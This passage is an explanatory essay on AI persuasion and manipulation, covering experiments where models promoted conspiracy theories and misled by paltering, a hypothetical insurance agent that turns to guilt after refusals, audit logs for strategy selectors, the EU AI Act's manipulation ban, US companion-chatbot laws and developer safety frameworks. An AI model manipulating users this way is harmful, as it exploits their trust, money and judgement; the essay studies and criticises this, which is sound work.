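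Users' own judgement was a poor safeguard. In the first two experiments, people rated the arguments for a conspiracy theory as stronger than the arguments against one, and found the model that made them more informative and more collaborative. They were more careful about what they would post in public. The proportion willing to share a post supporting a theory fell by 23.9 percentage points after they heard the case against it, but rose by less than 9 points with any of the models after they heard the case for it, and those increases could be due to chance.

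### What accuracy leaves open

A model can mislead people with true statements, which is called paltering. Even in the most accurate quarter of the conversations with standard GPT-4o, promoting a theory raised belief in it by 11.5 points, about as much as usual. When the researchers told the model to be accurate, belief still rose by 5.1 points in the most accurate quarter. Costello and colleagues describe how a model can palter by emphasising suggestive facts, leaving out context or placing true claims side by side so that they imply something false. Claude Opus 4.6 made false claims at about half the rate of Grok 4 and persuaded people at least as much.

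An instruction to be accurate must therefore also require the model to include the facts most likely to change the user's mind. For the charity, these include the eight projects that failed. To enforce this, someone has to compare the whole conversation with a list of important facts.

Requiring the system to be accurate also doesn't stop it from pressuring people. A fourth request for money contains no claim to check, and an appeal to guilt can be entirely true, so the limits on requests and strategies have to cover both.

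The instruction should also make the chatbot disclose its goal and whom it works for. This disclosure stops users from mistaking a fundraiser for a neutral adviser, though the experiment with index funds suggests it won't make the chatbot less influential.

### Records for an auditor

An auditor needs to know why the system chose each appeal. The finished conversation doesn't show this, and a count of manipulative cues is no substitute. For the user who has lost a job, one turn of a useful log might look like this:

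| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Signal | Worry about money, stated by the user; confidence 0.94 |
| Permitted strategies | Reassure, answer a question, end the attempt |
| Excluded strategies | Repeat the request, because the user mentioned money trouble |
| Scores | Reassure 0.41, answer 0.22, end 0.10 |
| Choice | Reassure, with a probability of 0.90 |
| Instruction | The full text that the model received |
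| Rejected drafts | Two, with the reason for each |
| Versions | Selector 12, reward 4, language model and date |

The log should also store the user's message and the reply. An auditor can then find every turn that followed a mention of money trouble and check whether the system asked for less or more. The auditor can also use the version numbers to rerun a choice with a changed message. If the system sometimes draws its strategy at random, the auditor can use the recorded probabilities to compare the strategies' effects fairly.

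A written explanation from the model is less reliable, as the therapy experiment by Williams and colleagues showed. Scores don't fully explain a choice either, but an auditor can test them by changing the input. When one language model both chooses the strategy and writes the reply, there may be no scores to record, and the auditor's main option is then to rerun altered conversations.

Detailed logs also create a privacy risk, because they contain what users have confided about their debts, health and fears. The operator should restrict access to the logs, delete them after a fixed period and keep them out of the selector's training data unless users have agreed to that use.

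### The European Union's ban

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned some kinds of manipulation since February 2025. Its first ban, in Article 5(1)(a), applies when all of these conditions hold:

1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. The aim or the effect is to distort someone's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
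3. The person takes a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

A related ban in Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, as the law firm Paul, Weiss explains. It too applies only if the system distorts a person's behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm. National authorities enforce both bans, and eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of a company's annual global turnover.

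According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban applies even when nobody intended to manipulate, although its text includes the word "purposefully". An operator therefore can't defend a selector by saying it learned to manipulate by accident during training.

The harm threshold excludes much more. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines on Article 5 give examples of systems that are unlikely to cause significant harm, and the law firm Arthur Cox lists some of these examples. One is a companion designed to make users more engaged, provided it uses no manipulative or deceptive practices. Another uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. It bypasses people's reasoning, so it does process harm in the sense used earlier, but the law allows it because the likely outcome is good.

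Akbulut and colleagues point out that Article 5 defines manipulation mainly by its outcome. They also suggest that small harms to individuals can add up to a large harm to society. Article 5 is hard to apply to a chatbot that uses guilt to get two euros from each of a million people, because the chatbot may never cause significant harm to any one of them.

### A sales agent that turns to guilt

Suppose an agent sells life insurance. It answers a customer's questions with facts, and the customer refuses twice. The selector then switches to guilt, and the agent suggests that the customer is neglecting their family. The customer buys a policy for €40 a month.

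The customer can read the appeal, so it isn't subliminal, but it could still count as purposefully manipulative. The log would show that the selector chose guilt because facts had failed, which suggests that the aim was to get round the customer's judgement. The insurer could reply that a duty to one's family is a genuine reason to buy life insurance. That reply is much stronger if the family has no cover than if the agent never asked whether it had any.

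On the next two conditions, the customer's two earlier refusals suggest that guilt changed the decision, but the customer might have agreed anyway after more thought. A trial in which the system randomly chose between guilt and more facts after a second refusal would provide better evidence. If an insurer had already run such a trial to improve sales, the results would be evidence against it.

The case would probably fail because a useful policy at an affordable price isn't a significant harm, even if the agent sold it unfairly. That could change if the customer was deep in debt and already had similar cover. If the selector had chosen an appeal to guilt because of the debt, the ban on exploiting an economic situation could also apply. That ban applies less clearly to loneliness, because anyone can be lonely, whatever their social or economic situation.

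Other laws may cover what Article 5 leaves out. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive always forbids sellers from guilt-tripping consumers by saying that the seller's job depends on the sale. It also forbids persistent, unwanted selling by telephone, email or other remote media. Neither rule requires proof of significant harm. An assessor who checks only Article 5 could therefore approve a sales agent that breaks consumer law.

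### American laws on companion chatbots

Two of the first American state laws on companion chatbots deal mainly with disclosure and suicide. New York's law, which took effect in November 2025, requires operators to remind users regularly that they aren't talking to a person and to have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts.

California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to make clear that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could think otherwise. Operators must also publish their procedure for dealing with users' suicidal thoughts and, at least every three hours, remind users they know to be minors to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue.

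Neither law contains a general ban on manipulation like the EU's. An early draft of California's SB 243 would have restricted unpredictable rewards that keep people chatting, but legislators removed that part. A companion chatbot could therefore comply with the disclosure rules and still try to keep a departing user by saying it has one more thing to tell them. The California law also excludes chatbots that businesses use only for customer service, which exempts many sales agents.

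### What model developers promise

The EU places separate duties on the companies that develop the most advanced models. They can show compliance by following a code of practice, which the European Commission describes as voluntary. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers must always assess, along with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers must estimate how likely and how severe each risk is, and keep reducing it until it is acceptable. The code concerns the model, so a charity that only builds a chatbot on an existing model has no duty under this chapter.

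Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026 version) sets a threshold for manipulation, which a model reaches if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations and severe harm could reasonably result. Such a model would need a documented argument that it was safe enough before release. The company calls the threshold exploratory because research on severe harm from manipulation has only begun. It recommends only moderate security against theft of such a model because it expects that the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself.

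OpenAI, by contrast, dropped persuasion from its *Preparedness Framework* in 2025. Persuasion was one of four categories in the first version, but the framework now covers only severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A risk must also be plausible, measurable, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI considers that persuasion doesn't meet these criteria and that many of its problems need solutions from society as a whole. It deals with the risk through rules for its models' behaviour, investigations of misuse, and limits on political campaigning.

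thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that persuasion didn't even remain a subject for research under the framework, and notes that similar frameworks at other companies lacked it too. The criteria do seem poorly suited to manipulation, which can do gradual damage to many people without a single disaster.

The risk has since returned in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. The framework lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks but sets capability levels only for the other three. OpenAI argues that monitoring a model after release often works better than testing it beforehand, especially against influence campaigns. That is reasonable for campaigns, which may be visible only across many accounts. But Costello and colleagues found large differences between models using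 a test that developers could run before release, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did best. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was revising its older framework in August 2026 because of a model's cybersecurity ability. The revision may therefore not bring persuasion back.

The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy acknowledged the risk from highly persuasive models but made no commitments about it, because the company thought the ability was not yet well enough understood. Anthropic addresses manipulation more directly in the constitution it uses to train its Claude models. The constitution says Claude should change people's minds only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument, and may appeal to emotion only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. It also treats it as a warning sign if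 Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing.

This principle is closer to what an assessor of a charity chatbot needs than a threshold for severe harm is, because it applies to a single reply. But a written principle doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it. Claude Opus 4.6 promoted conspiracy theories in 97% of conversations when the prompt told it to, so an operator still has to test the model with the instructions it will receive in use.
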